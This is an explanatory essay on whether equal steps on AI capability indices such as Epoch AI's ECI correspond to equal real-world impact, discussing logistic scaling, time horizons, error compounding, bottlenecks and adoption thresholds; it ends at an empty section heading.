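# Do Equal Steps on AI Capability Scales Mean Equal Real-World Impact?

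## What does a step on a capability scale measure?

Researchers test artificial intelligence (AI) models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks in mathematics, programming, science and other fields, scored from 0% to 100%. A capability scale, or capability index, uses a statistical method to combine a model's results on many benchmarks into a single number. This makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, and to track progress for longer than any one benchmark allows, since models now tend to get close to the maximum score on a benchmark within months or a few years. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains one such scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 on the ECI, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.

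In Epoch AI's table, based on its data of 1 September 2026, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) scores 135, five points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) scores 155, five points above GPT-5. Is the move from 150 to 155 worth as much in the world as the move from 130 to 135? "Worth" could mean the work that the better model takes over, the money that people pay for it, or the harm that somebody can do with it. A five-point difference in score doesn't measure any of these. The question is somewhat urgent because scores are rising quickly. The frontier, the best score that any model has reached by a given date, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At that pace, a five-point step takes a little over four months.

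### How the index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. They assume that one number, C, can stand for a model's capability, and that two numbers can describe a benchmark: its difficulty, D, and its slope, α. The three together predict the model's score:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A much weaker model scores close to 0% and a much stronger one close to 100%. Epoch AI explains in its plain-language account of the method that the benchmark is nearly useless for telling models apart near either extreme. In the middle of the curve, the score rises roughly in a straight line with capability, and the slope determines how fast.

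A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had scores on only some of the benchmarks, but enough had scores on several to link the results. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which keeps the formula and adds a range of plausible values for every model. The approach comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who took different exams.

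On a benchmark with a slope of 1, in the raw units of the original paper, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A model one unit below that level scores 27%, a model two units above it scores 88%, and a model three units above it scores 95%. One unit of capability therefore adds 23 percentage points between 27% and 50%, but only 7 between 88% and 95%. Each unit multiplies the odds of success, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, by about 2.7, and so adds a constant amount to their logarithm, the log-odds. The odds are about 0.37 at a score of 27%, 1 at 50%, and a little over 7 at 88%.

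The published index uses much smaller units. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale, but different slopes. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, models at 140, 145 and 150 should score 25%, 48% and 72%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, the same models should score 39%, 49% and 59%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

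By the same formula, the step from 130 to 135 on the ECI raises the expected ARC-AGI score from about 4% to 10%, and the step from 155 to 160 raises it from 88% to about 95%. Five ECI points can therefore raise the expected score by 6, 23 or 7 percentage points, depending on where the model starts. Each step still multiplies the odds of success on ARC-AGI by the same factor, about 2.9.

Epoch AI's claim for its index, ECI, is narrower than many readings of it. Epoch AI calls the scale linear and holds that, in theory, a ten-point jump should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI. For example, when it launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, a measure of how long a task a model can complete.

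Absolute values on the index also mean nothing by themselves. Predicted scores stay the same if the same constant is added to every C and D, or if every C and D is multiplied by some factor and every slope is divided by it. The zero and the size of the unit are therefore arbitrary. Epoch AI set them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but in the paper's raw units GPT-5 (in its "high" setting) had a capability of 2.65. So the index doesn't show that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Differences between scores can still be compared, as with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, provided that the differences themselves are sound.

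Scores on Epoch AI's index are fairly noisy. Claude Fable 5 led the index in June 2026 with a score of 162.5, and its 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8. Gaps of a point or two between leading models are well within that range.

Other indices are even less stable. When Artificial Analysis replaced three older tests in its Intelligence Index with three new ones, the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a...*. The models had not become worse, so a five-point gain on that index is meaningful only if the version number is given.

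### The time horizon

The measure in Epoch AI's example comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR uses about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to do many of them and records how long they take, and it estimates the length of the rest. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve of success against task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

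A time horizon is easy to overinterpret because it is expressed in minutes and hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works unattended for two hours, or that it can do everything a person does in that time. The hours measure how long people take, and the model is usually several times faster. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, unlike the work in most jobs. The people who set the times also had little prior context, so they were more like new hires than experienced colleagues. The horizon also averages very uneven results within the suite. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

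METR's measurements provide a check on Epoch AI's rule of thumb. The table lists the time horizons from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) beside the ECI values from September 2026. The last two columns are calculated from these figures and compare each model with the one in the row above.

| Model | ECI | 50% time horizon | ECI points per doubling of the horizon | Minutes added per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
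| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 3.5 minutes | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 60 minutes | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 121 minutes | 5.2 | 11.6 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 214 minutes | 3.6 | 31.6 |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the time horizon doubled 5.9 times while the index rose by about 24 points, or roughly four points per doubling. This is close to Epoch AI's figure of five, given how uncertain the inputs are. METR's 95% intervals run from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and from 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 is nine points wide. Ho and colleagues had found a similar relation using a different method. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models for which METR had results, and tested it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85), compared with a median of 62% for single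 benchmarks. Converted to ECI points, their line implies that the time horizon doubles about every 4.5 points.

The last column shows a different pattern from the one before it. A point on the index corresponded to less than four extra minutes between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more than half an hour between o3 and GPT-5. The first doubling after GPT-4 took the horizon from 3.5 to 7 minutes, while the next doubling after GPT-5 would add more than three and a half hours. The step from 150 to 155 is therefore many times larger than the step from 130 to 135 in terms of the length of job someone can hand over, though the two are about the same in proportional terms.

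It is tempting to ask which of the two pictures is right: the steady climb of the index or the steep exponential of the horizon. But the two measures differ less than their charts suggest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the horizon:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here h is the model's horizon, t is the length of the task and β is a slope. The formula has the same form as the ECI's, with the logarithm of the horizon replacing capability and the logarithm of the task's length replacing difficulty. METR converts the logarithm back into minutes when it publishes, so the curve rises exponentially. Epoch AI's April 2026 report *Have AI capabilities accelerated* keeps the logarithm when it compares the horizon with the ECI, because this makes progress in the horizon approximately linear. To a large extent, then, the straight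 line and the exponential curve show the same progress on different scales.

Treating the minutes as amounts of capability leads to odd conclusions. After METR corrected a mistake in its method in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, had one of 719, a difference of 426 minutes. This one update, released less than three months after Opus 4.5, would then be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which added up to 293 minutes. On the ECI, the same update is a gain of five points, a quarter of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

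These figures are fragile because Opus 4.6 is near the upper end of what METR's tasks can measure. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the model's horizon fell to 431 minutes (7 hours 11 minutes), and its gain over its predecessor was no longer larger than all earlier gains combined. But the argument does not depend on this pair of models, because each time a quantity doubles, it adds as much as in its whole previous history. Anyone who accepts minutes as the true unit of capability must therefore conclude, every few months, that AI has again gained as much capability as in all the years before.

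Part of the explanation may lie with people rather than AI, because the time a person needs tends to multiply as tasks get harder. A somewhat harder problem takes twice as long, and a harder one again takes four times as long. Completion times for people of different skill also tend to differ by a factor rather than a fixed number of minutes. METR's data fit this pattern. Its analysis of repeated attempts found that 80% of individual human times lie within a factor of about three of a task's estimated true length. If human time rises exponentially with difficulty, a model that improves in equal steps of difficulty will show an exponentially growing time horizon. The argument that hours are still the right unit because employers buy labour by the hour is a claim about economic value, and it would need evidence from the economy.

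### Why order survives better than spacing

An ordinal scale shows which of two things has more of a quantity, but not how much more. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, a higher number means only that a mineral scratches those with lower numbers. Measured with an instrument, the step from corundum (9) to diamond (10) is larger than all the steps below it combined. On an interval scale such as Celsius, equal differences in number represent equal differences in the quantity, so ten degrees is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale.

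The ECI looks like an interval scale, but its spacing depends on the choice of the logistic curve. Suppose someone applies an order-preserving transformation to the estimated capabilities, which keeps the ranking but may stretch or shrink the gaps. The new scale might spread out the models above 150 and squeeze together those below 130. If each benchmark's curve is then redrawn to fit the new scale, every predicted score stays the same, so no benchmark result could show which scale is better. The method excludes the second scale by stipulating that all benchmarks share one curve, which may shift sideways or become steeper but may not otherwise change shape. Ho and colleagues chose the logistic curve because it was simple and because benchmark scores generally trace a rough S against time and computing power. These are sensible reasons for a convention, but they do not establish how much capability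 separates a score of 50% from one of 88%.

METR's report on its modelling assumptions gives an idea of how much such a choice can matter. METR tried about a dozen ways of drawing the curve through Opus 4.6's results, and the reasonable ones gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. The choice mattered less for models nearer the middle of the task suite. Another plausible S-curve would presumably also shift the gaps on the ECI somewhat but leave the broad picture unchanged. The assumption matters most at the frontier, where the tests are running out of hard questions and where people most want to interpret the gaps.

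Steps that are far apart on the scale are also hard to compare, because hardly any benchmark can measure both. A test that separates models at 100 and 110 is usually too easy for models at 140 and 150, so the claim that the two steps are equal depends on a chain of overlapping tests in between. That chain changes over time, because test makers aim new tests at what current models can almost do.

So far, this section has covered only the link between scores and the ability behind them. A second link runs from that ability to whatever people want from it. In a language exam, for example, a candidate with a higher mark probably has a better command of the language, and someone with a better command probably makes a better court interpreter. As long as both relationships are increasing, higher marks go with greater usefulness, but equal steps in the mark need not bring equal steps in usefulness.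 Ten more marks may reflect a handful of idioms at one point on the scale and real fluency at another, and a court has no use for an interpreter below a certain standard and little extra use for one far above it. The steps in usefulness would be equal only if both relationships were linear or their curves cancelled out exactly. Economists of education have struggled with this problem in school test scores.

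A capability scale ranks models more reliably than it measures the distances between them, but even the ranking can change with the type of task, because a single score combines different strengths. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on the general index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On the version of the index that uses only software engineering benchmarks, Fable 5.1 leads with 167 to Astra's 164. A software company that bought the model with the higher general score could therefore get the one that is worse at programming. Models with the same general score can also differ on another test. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both score 150 on the ECI, but METR's January table gives them horizons of 214 and 320 minutes. The intervals around these values overlap widely, so the difference may be partly chance. Even so, a reader who assumed that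 equal index scores meant equal horizons could be off by about 50%, and the horizon is itself only a test result.

### What the scale can do without measuring impact

Someone who builds or uses such an index can reply that a point on it does not need to be worth a fixed sum of money or a fixed number of jobs. Ho and colleagues set out to compare models that had taken different tests and to follow progress over years in which single benchmarks came and went, and neither purpose requires a fixed value per point. A thermometer is useful to a farmer even though crops do not grow in proportion to temperature. The index also organizes data that would otherwise be very hard to survey. Its ranking agrees with users' general experience of the models, and it predicts time horizons, which were not used to build it, better than most single benchmarks do.

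The reply seems right for ranking models but only partly right for trends. Smoothly stretching a scale can bend a straight trend into a curve, so we can conclude little from the frontier's straight-line rise since September 2024 alone. On another, equally admissible scale, it would curve. But smooth stretching can't create or remove a sudden break in a trend. It also preserves the ratio of the speeds just before and just after the break, because it stretches the steps on either side by the same factor. A claim that progress suddenly sped up or slowed down at a certain date can therefore be sound even if the scale's units have no fixed meaning.

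Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, and cites as support a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon that October. The later analysis of September 2026 puts the rise at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. These comparisons assume that the scale is smooth. In 2024, however, benchmark makers also released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the new models' strengths. If these tests separate models more sharply than older ones in a way that the common curve fails to absorb, the scale itself has a kink at about the same date as the trend. METR's suite also changes in character, from a collection of very short tasks to longer ones. The two measures may therefore share a distortion, and their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The natural reading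 is still that something changed in 2024, since a new type of model did arrive, but the size of the change is much less certain, as the gap between 90% and 40% suggests.

The reply justifies the index only for a limited purpose, so it cannot support using the index to measure impact. Epoch AI draws the same limit when it distinguishes being "impressive" from the other things people care about. Those things have to be measured separately, in their own units. Economic measures are attractive mainly because their units, such as pounds of revenue, already count something people want.

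### The response curve

A response curve shows how an outcome changes with capability. The capability index is on the horizontal axis, and the outcome is on the vertical axis. The outcome might be revenue, the share of tasks that AI takes over, or the number of successful attacks on computer systems. The effect of a five-point gain is how much the curve rises over those five points, so equal steps have equal effects only where the curve is straight.

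Four simple shapes show how far the answer can vary. The outcomes in the table are invented and their units are arbitrary.

| Shape of the response curve | At 130 | At 135 | At 150 | At 155 | Effect of 130 → 135 | Effect of 150 → 155 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 30 | 35 | 50 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| Exponential (doubles every five points) | 1 | 2 | 16 | 32 | 1 | 16 |
| S-shaped (steepest at 140) | 12 | 27 | 88 | 95 | 15 | 7 |
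| Stepped (threshold at 152) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

On the exponential curve, equal steps bring equal percentage changes in the outcome, and the later step brings sixteen times the absolute change of the earlier one. METR's horizon, measured in minutes, behaves roughly like this. On the S-shaped curve, the later step brings the smaller change because most of the possible gain has already occurred by 150. The stepped curve is the extreme case of a threshold effect, in which the outcome changes little until capability passes a certain level and then changes a lot. Somebody who tracked such an outcome from 130 to 150 would have seen no change over those twenty points, and might reasonably have concluded that the index was unrelated to it.

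These shapes depend on the scale along the horizontal axis. Stretching the upper end of the ECI, for example, can turn an exponential curve into a straight line. Rescaling moves the points sideways but doesn't change which outcome goes with which model. If firms that switch from a certain model to its successor get a tenth more work done, they do so whether the gap on the index is five points or fifty. Although the spacing of the scale is partly a convention, enough observations like this give a step on the scale a meaning for that outcome, over the range they cover.

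There is no reason to expect the curve relating score to impact to be the same for every task. A model with a score of 155 could be well past the level needed to draft routine letters, on the steep part of the curve for programming, and still below the threshold for some dangerous skill. Revenue figures, a controlled trial with office workers and a test of hacking ability each provide points on a different curve. Even a curve that has been straight from 130 to 155 may bend at 160.

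## How can a small gain in capability have a large effect?

### Errors compound over long tasks

Many jobs consist of a long series of steps, and one wrong step can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a job of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. When n is large, a small difference in p makes a large difference in the job's chance of success.

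| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Longest job with at least 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 13% | under 0.1% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.1% | 68 steps |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 692 steps |

Somebody who tests only single steps sees a gain of less than two percentage points between the first row and the last, but the chance of completing a 100-step job rises from about one in eight to nine in ten. The 10-step job was already fairly likely to succeed, and the 1,000-step job only becomes feasible in the last row. The value of the same gain therefore depends on how long the job is.

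The effect carries over to an index such as the ECI. Suppose that reliability per step rose with the index as ARC-AGI scores do, so that each five-point gain multiplied the odds of completing a step by about 2.9. Over four such gains, a model that starts at 94.5% per step would reach 98%, 99.3%, 99.75% and 99.9%. Its success rate on a 100-step job would rise from 0.3% to 13%, 49%, 78% and 92%. The four equal gains on the index would therefore add 13, 36, 29 and 14 percentage points, forming an S-shaped curve even though the model itself improves quite smoothly.

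*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives the formula behind the table's last column. The longest job a model completes with probability s is ln(s) / ln(p) steps. The paper argues that short-task benchmarks can therefore make progress look slow while the length of tasks models can complete grows exponentially.

One experiment tested how task length alone affects a model's accuracy. Each model had a list that assigned whole numbers to common five-letter words. In each turn it received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first.

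In a second experiment, the models received all the words at once and could reason before answering. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list that each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If every step carried the same independent risk of error, these lengths would correspond to 99.81%, 99.95% and 99.99% accuracy per step. GPT-5 would then be less than 0.2 percentage points more accurate per step than Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet able to handle a list 18 times as long. The task is artificial, and a model can in theory split the additions into parallel parts, so the results are weak evidence of how long these models could have worked on a real project.

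In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied a similar idea to METR's tasks, using human working time instead of steps. In his model, an agent (an AI model that acts on its own over many steps) has the same chance of failing in each minute of work that the task would take a person. Its success rate therefore falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its 50% time horizon is the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a one-hour horizon should complete a four-hour task about 6% of the time, and one with a two-hour horizon should complete it 25% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time, an agent would need tasks about 1/70 as long as its horizon, which is less than a minute if the horizon is an hour.

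Ord found that his one-parameter curve fitted METR's results for six agents roughly as well as METR's two-parameter curve. Ord's curve predicts an 80% horizon of about a third of the 50% horizon, while METR had measured a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He presented the match as suggestive and called for a formal statistical comparison.

### When steps are not independent

These calculations assume that every step is equally risky and that nobody fixes errors. Both assumptions can fail, with opposite effects on the result. A programming agent can run its code, notice a mistake and fix it. If it fixes nine out of ten errors, its reliability per step rises in effect from 98% to 99.8%, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 13% to 82%. Learning to recover from mistakes could therefore matter more than making somewhat fewer of them. But *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that prompting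 models to reconsider their answers can also make correct ones wrong.

A model's errors can also lead it to make more errors. Sinha and colleagues replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the number of wrong answers in the history rose, even for larger models. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before they answer remained stable in accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Training models to reason may therefore have made earlier errors less likely to cause new ones, at least on a simple task.

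In February 2026, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* accepts a reanalysis of METR's data by Hamilton (2026), who fitted a curve with an additional parameter, k. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is lower, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people.

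The jump is smaller with k at 0.6. Doubling the horizon from one hour to two raises success on a four-hour task from 20% to 35%, compared with 6% to 25% under the constant rate. High reliability also becomes harder to reach, because the 99% horizon shrinks to less than a thousandth of the 50% horizon. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, yet Ord reports that their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. Much useful work needs 99% reliability, and we can infer little from the data about how quickly small gains will achieve it.

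It's also unclear whether the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. At longer lengths, most of the successes come from the easy tasks, so the average failure rate appears to fall. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that the model either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of METR's sets of repeated attempts, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

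A 50% success rate often means that a model can do half of the tasks and can't do the other half. As models improve, success on many individual tasks may rise more suddenly than gradually, even where the compounding of small random errors doesn't explain the failures well.

### Bottlenecks and weak links

A model that completes its steps reliably may still leave part of the job to people. If AI does a share s of the work in almost no time, and people do the rest as before, the whole job gets done 1/(1 − s) times as fast. A share of 50% makes the job 2 times as fast, 80% makes it 5 times, 90% makes it 10 times and 99% makes it 100 times. Raising the share from 80% to 90% therefore doubles the speed, and raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies the speed by ten.

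Other gains add almost nothing under the same formula. If AI does 80% of a job ten times as fast as people do, the whole job runs 3.6 times as fast. Making the AI another ten times faster raises that only to 4.8 times, and no further speedup can raise it above 5. A model could therefore improve greatly at everything it already does and add little to output until it can also do part of the remaining 20%.

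However, the steepness depends on the measure. On a job that takes people 100 hours, going from automating 80% of the work to 90% saves ten hours, and going from 90% to 99% saves nine. Hours saved therefore rise in a straight line, while output per human hour rises more and more steeply. That steep rise matters only to someone who can use much more output. A company that needs one set of annual accounts, for example, gains little from being able to produce a hundred.

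The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory (1993) is a stricter version of the bottleneck idea, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In David Autor's summary, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), the whole production process fails if any one step fails, and making one step more reliable raises the value of the others. Imas gives everyday examples in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, such as a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

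In an O-ring process, the qualities of the tasks multiply. If AI does nine of ten tasks at 99% quality and the tenth at 50%, the product is 46%. Cutting the failures on the nine good tasks by a factor of ten raises the product to only 50%, while raising the weak task to 99% brings it to 90%. But the first change is larger in log-odds, the unit behind the ECI. It adds about 2.3 units on each of nine tasks, or about 21 in total, while the second adds 4.6 on one task. An index that weighted all ten tasks equally would therefore show a larger capability gain for the change that improves output less.

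*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to workers who divide a fixed amount of time among their tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others. The return to automating a task therefore depends on which other tasks the firm has already automated. In the model, firms automate in discrete steps even when machine quality improves smoothly, and they sometimes have to automate several tasks at once. Gans and Goldfarb also find that workers can earn more under partial automation, because it makes the remaining human tasks more valuable.

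Applied to a whole economy, the argument suggests that faster growth may take a long time to arrive. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of such weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a growth model on this idea and call their numbers preliminary. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites forecasts from the model in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. He attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

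A weak link limits output less when people can work around it. A firm can drop a step that AI handles badly, redesign the product or hire more people for the remaining work. The O-ring model fits a space shuttle much better than a newsletter, which can still go out with a clumsy paragraph. But where the links are essential, a modest gain in the right skill can allow earlier gains that had shown no effect to start making a difference.

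Jones points out that weak links can also speed up harm, because an attacker who breaks one link in a financial system may damage the whole chain. But attackers also face bottlenecks, since they must complete a series of steps to get in.

### When people switch to AI

People keep doing work that AI can do until handing it over saves them time. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) compare the time a step takes with AI and by hand. With AI, a worker writes a request and checks the result, repeating both until the AI succeeds. The expected time is the time for one attempt divided by the success rate. The worker switches to AI when this is less than the time needed to do the step by hand.

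In one of their examples, a step takes 6 units of time by hand, and each attempt with AI takes 3.5 units to request and check. If the AI succeeds 30% of the time, using it takes 11.7 units on average, so the worker does the step by hand. At a 55% success rate, the average time falls to 6.4 units, which is still slower than working by hand. The worker switches to the AI at about 58%, so nearly all of the progress from 30% to 58% would not change how people work.

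Several steps can also move to AI at once, because a worwho hands over consecutive steps has to check only the last. Demirer and colleagues describe a step that takes 8 units by hand and 6 to check, with an AI success rate of 70%. Giving AI that step alone isn't worthwhile, because it would take 6/0.7, or about 8.6 units. Two such steps in a row would take 6/0.7², or about 12.2 units, compared with 16 by hand. By the same formula, AI becomes worthwhile for the pair at a success rate of about 61%, but for a single step only at 75%. An improvement from 60% to 62% therefore makes it worthwhile to give AI both steps.

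However, the worker saves nothing at the moment of switching, because the two methods cost the same. The saving grows as the model improves further. The amount of work people hand to AI and an AI company's revenue can therefore jump, while productivity only starts to rise faster.

Demirer and colleagues compared the model's predictions with data on the tasks that people give to Claude. Steps that people handed to AI tended to be next to each other in a workflow, and a given kind of step was more likely to go to AI when the steps next to it did. This supports the idea that steps switch to AI in groups, but a snapshot of usage can't show whether they switched abruptly.

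Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes two times when AI seemed to become good enough for a large group of people. The "ChatGPT moment" came when AI could hold a reasonably coherent conversation about almost any topic. The "Claude Code moment", named after Anthropic's programming agent, came when AI could make a reasonable attempt at almost any coding task. Claude Code appeared in 2025 and the way programmers worked changed, but the frontier of the ECI showed no matching break in its trend. This is consistent with capability rising steadily past a threshold.

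A large effect that seems to come from a small gain in capability could also come from products and habits catching up with an ability that models already had. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but built it on a model that had finished training early that year. The release gave the public a free and simple way to talk to that model. Claude Code gave a model access to a programmer's files and let it run commands, so it could see its own errors and try again. Programmers also needed time to learn which jobs to hand over.

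Adaptation of this kind can take far longer than developing the technology. Inventors developed mechanical switching for telephone calls in the 1880s. Feigenbaum and Gross found that AT&T, then the largest American firm, began to replace its operators only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish. The operators' work was tied to nearly every other activity in the business, so the company first had to adapt its business and the technology to each other.

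Separating the two explanations would require testing the older model in the new product and the newer model in the old one. If people had avoided the older model in either product, its ability was the obstacle. Ability and product may well both have mattered, since a better product also makes a model more reliable. Without such a comparison, we can't tell which score on the index, if any, triggered a surge in users. The same uncertainty applies to forecasts. Epoch AI suggests that fast, reliable use of ordinary computer programs is the next ability that could widen adoption, but can't say how fast or reliable it has to be.

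### A small lead in a competitive market

Competition can magnify the effect of a small gain in capability, even if the gain enables no new tasks. If two models cost the same and switching is easy, buyers have little reason to choose the worse one. Epoch AI notes that if winner-take-all effects are very strong, even a small gap in capability could let the leading developers capture most of the value.

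The size of the effect depends on how accurately buyers can tell the models apart and how much they agree about what they want. Suppose one model leads by one point on the index, and buyers' estimates of the gap are normally distributed around the true value. If the standard deviation is 5 points, 58% of buyers choose the leader, compared with 98% if it is half a point.

The best model is less likely to take the whole market when its lead falls within the margin of error or when rankings change with the type of task. Contracts, habits and price differences also make this less likely. Market share also depends on relative position, so a five-point gain that every rival matches wins no customers from them, though it may make the whole market larger. A gain can therefore raise a developer's revenue sharply while creating little new value for anyone else, because most of the added revenue is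 taken from a competitor.

### Many thresholds can add up to a smooth curve

A sudden improvement on one task doesn't necessarily cause a sudden change in the economy. Tasks differ in difficulty, and users differ in how much an error harms them, how much they earn and how easily they can check the result. If each combination of task and user has its own threshold, a steadily improving model crosses the thresholds one after another. METR's results suggest how this can work. Models tend to pass or fail a given task consistently, yet their average success rate across many tasks declines smoothly as the tasks get longer.

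AT&T's history follows the same pattern. At first, automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets, so it spread as the technology improved and service areas grew. A single city might change over abruptly, while nationwide adoption rose for decades.

In this invented example, each task becomes worth automating at a certain ECI score, and these thresholds are normally distributed around 160. The share of all tasks that a five-point gain makes worth automating depends heavily on how spread out the thresholds are. The table gives that share for two values of the standard deviation.

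| Gain on the index | Standard deviation of 10 points | Standard deviation of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 130 → 135 | 0.5% | almost none |
| 150 → 155 | 15% | 0.6% |
| 158 → 163 | 20% | 77% |
| 180 → 185 | 1.7% | almost none |

With the wide spread, progress looks gradual for years, and no five-point step unlocks more than about a fifth of the tasks. One step unlocks more than three quarters of them with the narrow spread. Equal steps still have unequal effects with the wide spread, because the curve is smooth but not straight. The gain from 150 to 155 unlocks about nine times as many tasks as the gain from 180 to 185.

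The smoothing argument therefore works to the extent that thresholds are spread out and have different causes. But many thresholds could share a cause. If thousands of office tasks require a model that can reliably operate the same kinds of software, they may all become feasible within a few months of each other. A change in the law or a successful product could have a similar effect. Counting every task equally can also mislead, because one task may hold up many others, as telephone switching did at AT&T. Tests that measure success on work tasks can help to settle how widely the thresholds are spread in real work.

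### Do the jumps come from pass-or-fail scoring?

Some apparent jumps in AI ability may result from how researchers score their tests. Before 2023, several groups had reported "emergent abilities", which small language models seemed to lack and larger ones suddenly had. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo challenged these reports in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They found that the arithmetic ability of GPT-3 models appeared to jump with model size when only a perfectly correct answer counted, but improved smoothly when they measured how far each answer was from the correct one. They also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing suitable measures.

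The arithmetic for long tasks also applies to long answers. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time will get a ten-digit answer fully right 11% of the time. At 90% per digit, that rises to 35%, and at 99%, to 90%. A steady gain in underlying skill can look like a breakthrough if the test gives credit only when all ten digits are correct.

Later work suggests that scoring explains some of the jumps but perhaps not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tests, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain value, then improved. This pattern persisted under continuous measures of performance. Whether an ability counts as emerging suddenly therefore depends on the task and the quantity used to compare models,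 as well as on the scoring.

The dispute matters less for real-world impact than it may seem to, because many outcomes are pass or fail. A ten-digit access code with one wrong digit doesn't open the lock. Giving partial credit for such a task would smooth the graph of scores, but the outcome would still change abruptly. Much other work is useful even when it is imperfect. A translation with a few mistakes still saves the editor time. For this kind of work, a pass-or-fail test makes the benefit look more sudden than it is.

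A continuous measure can give early warning even when the outcome is all-or-nothing. In the 100-step illustration, a model with 94.5% reliability per step completes the job 0.3% of the time, so an observer who counts only finished jobs would see almost no successes. Ten index points later, the model completes about half of them. Measuring the individual steps would have shown the model getting closer to that point.

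## Do work tasks become automatable suddenly or gradually?

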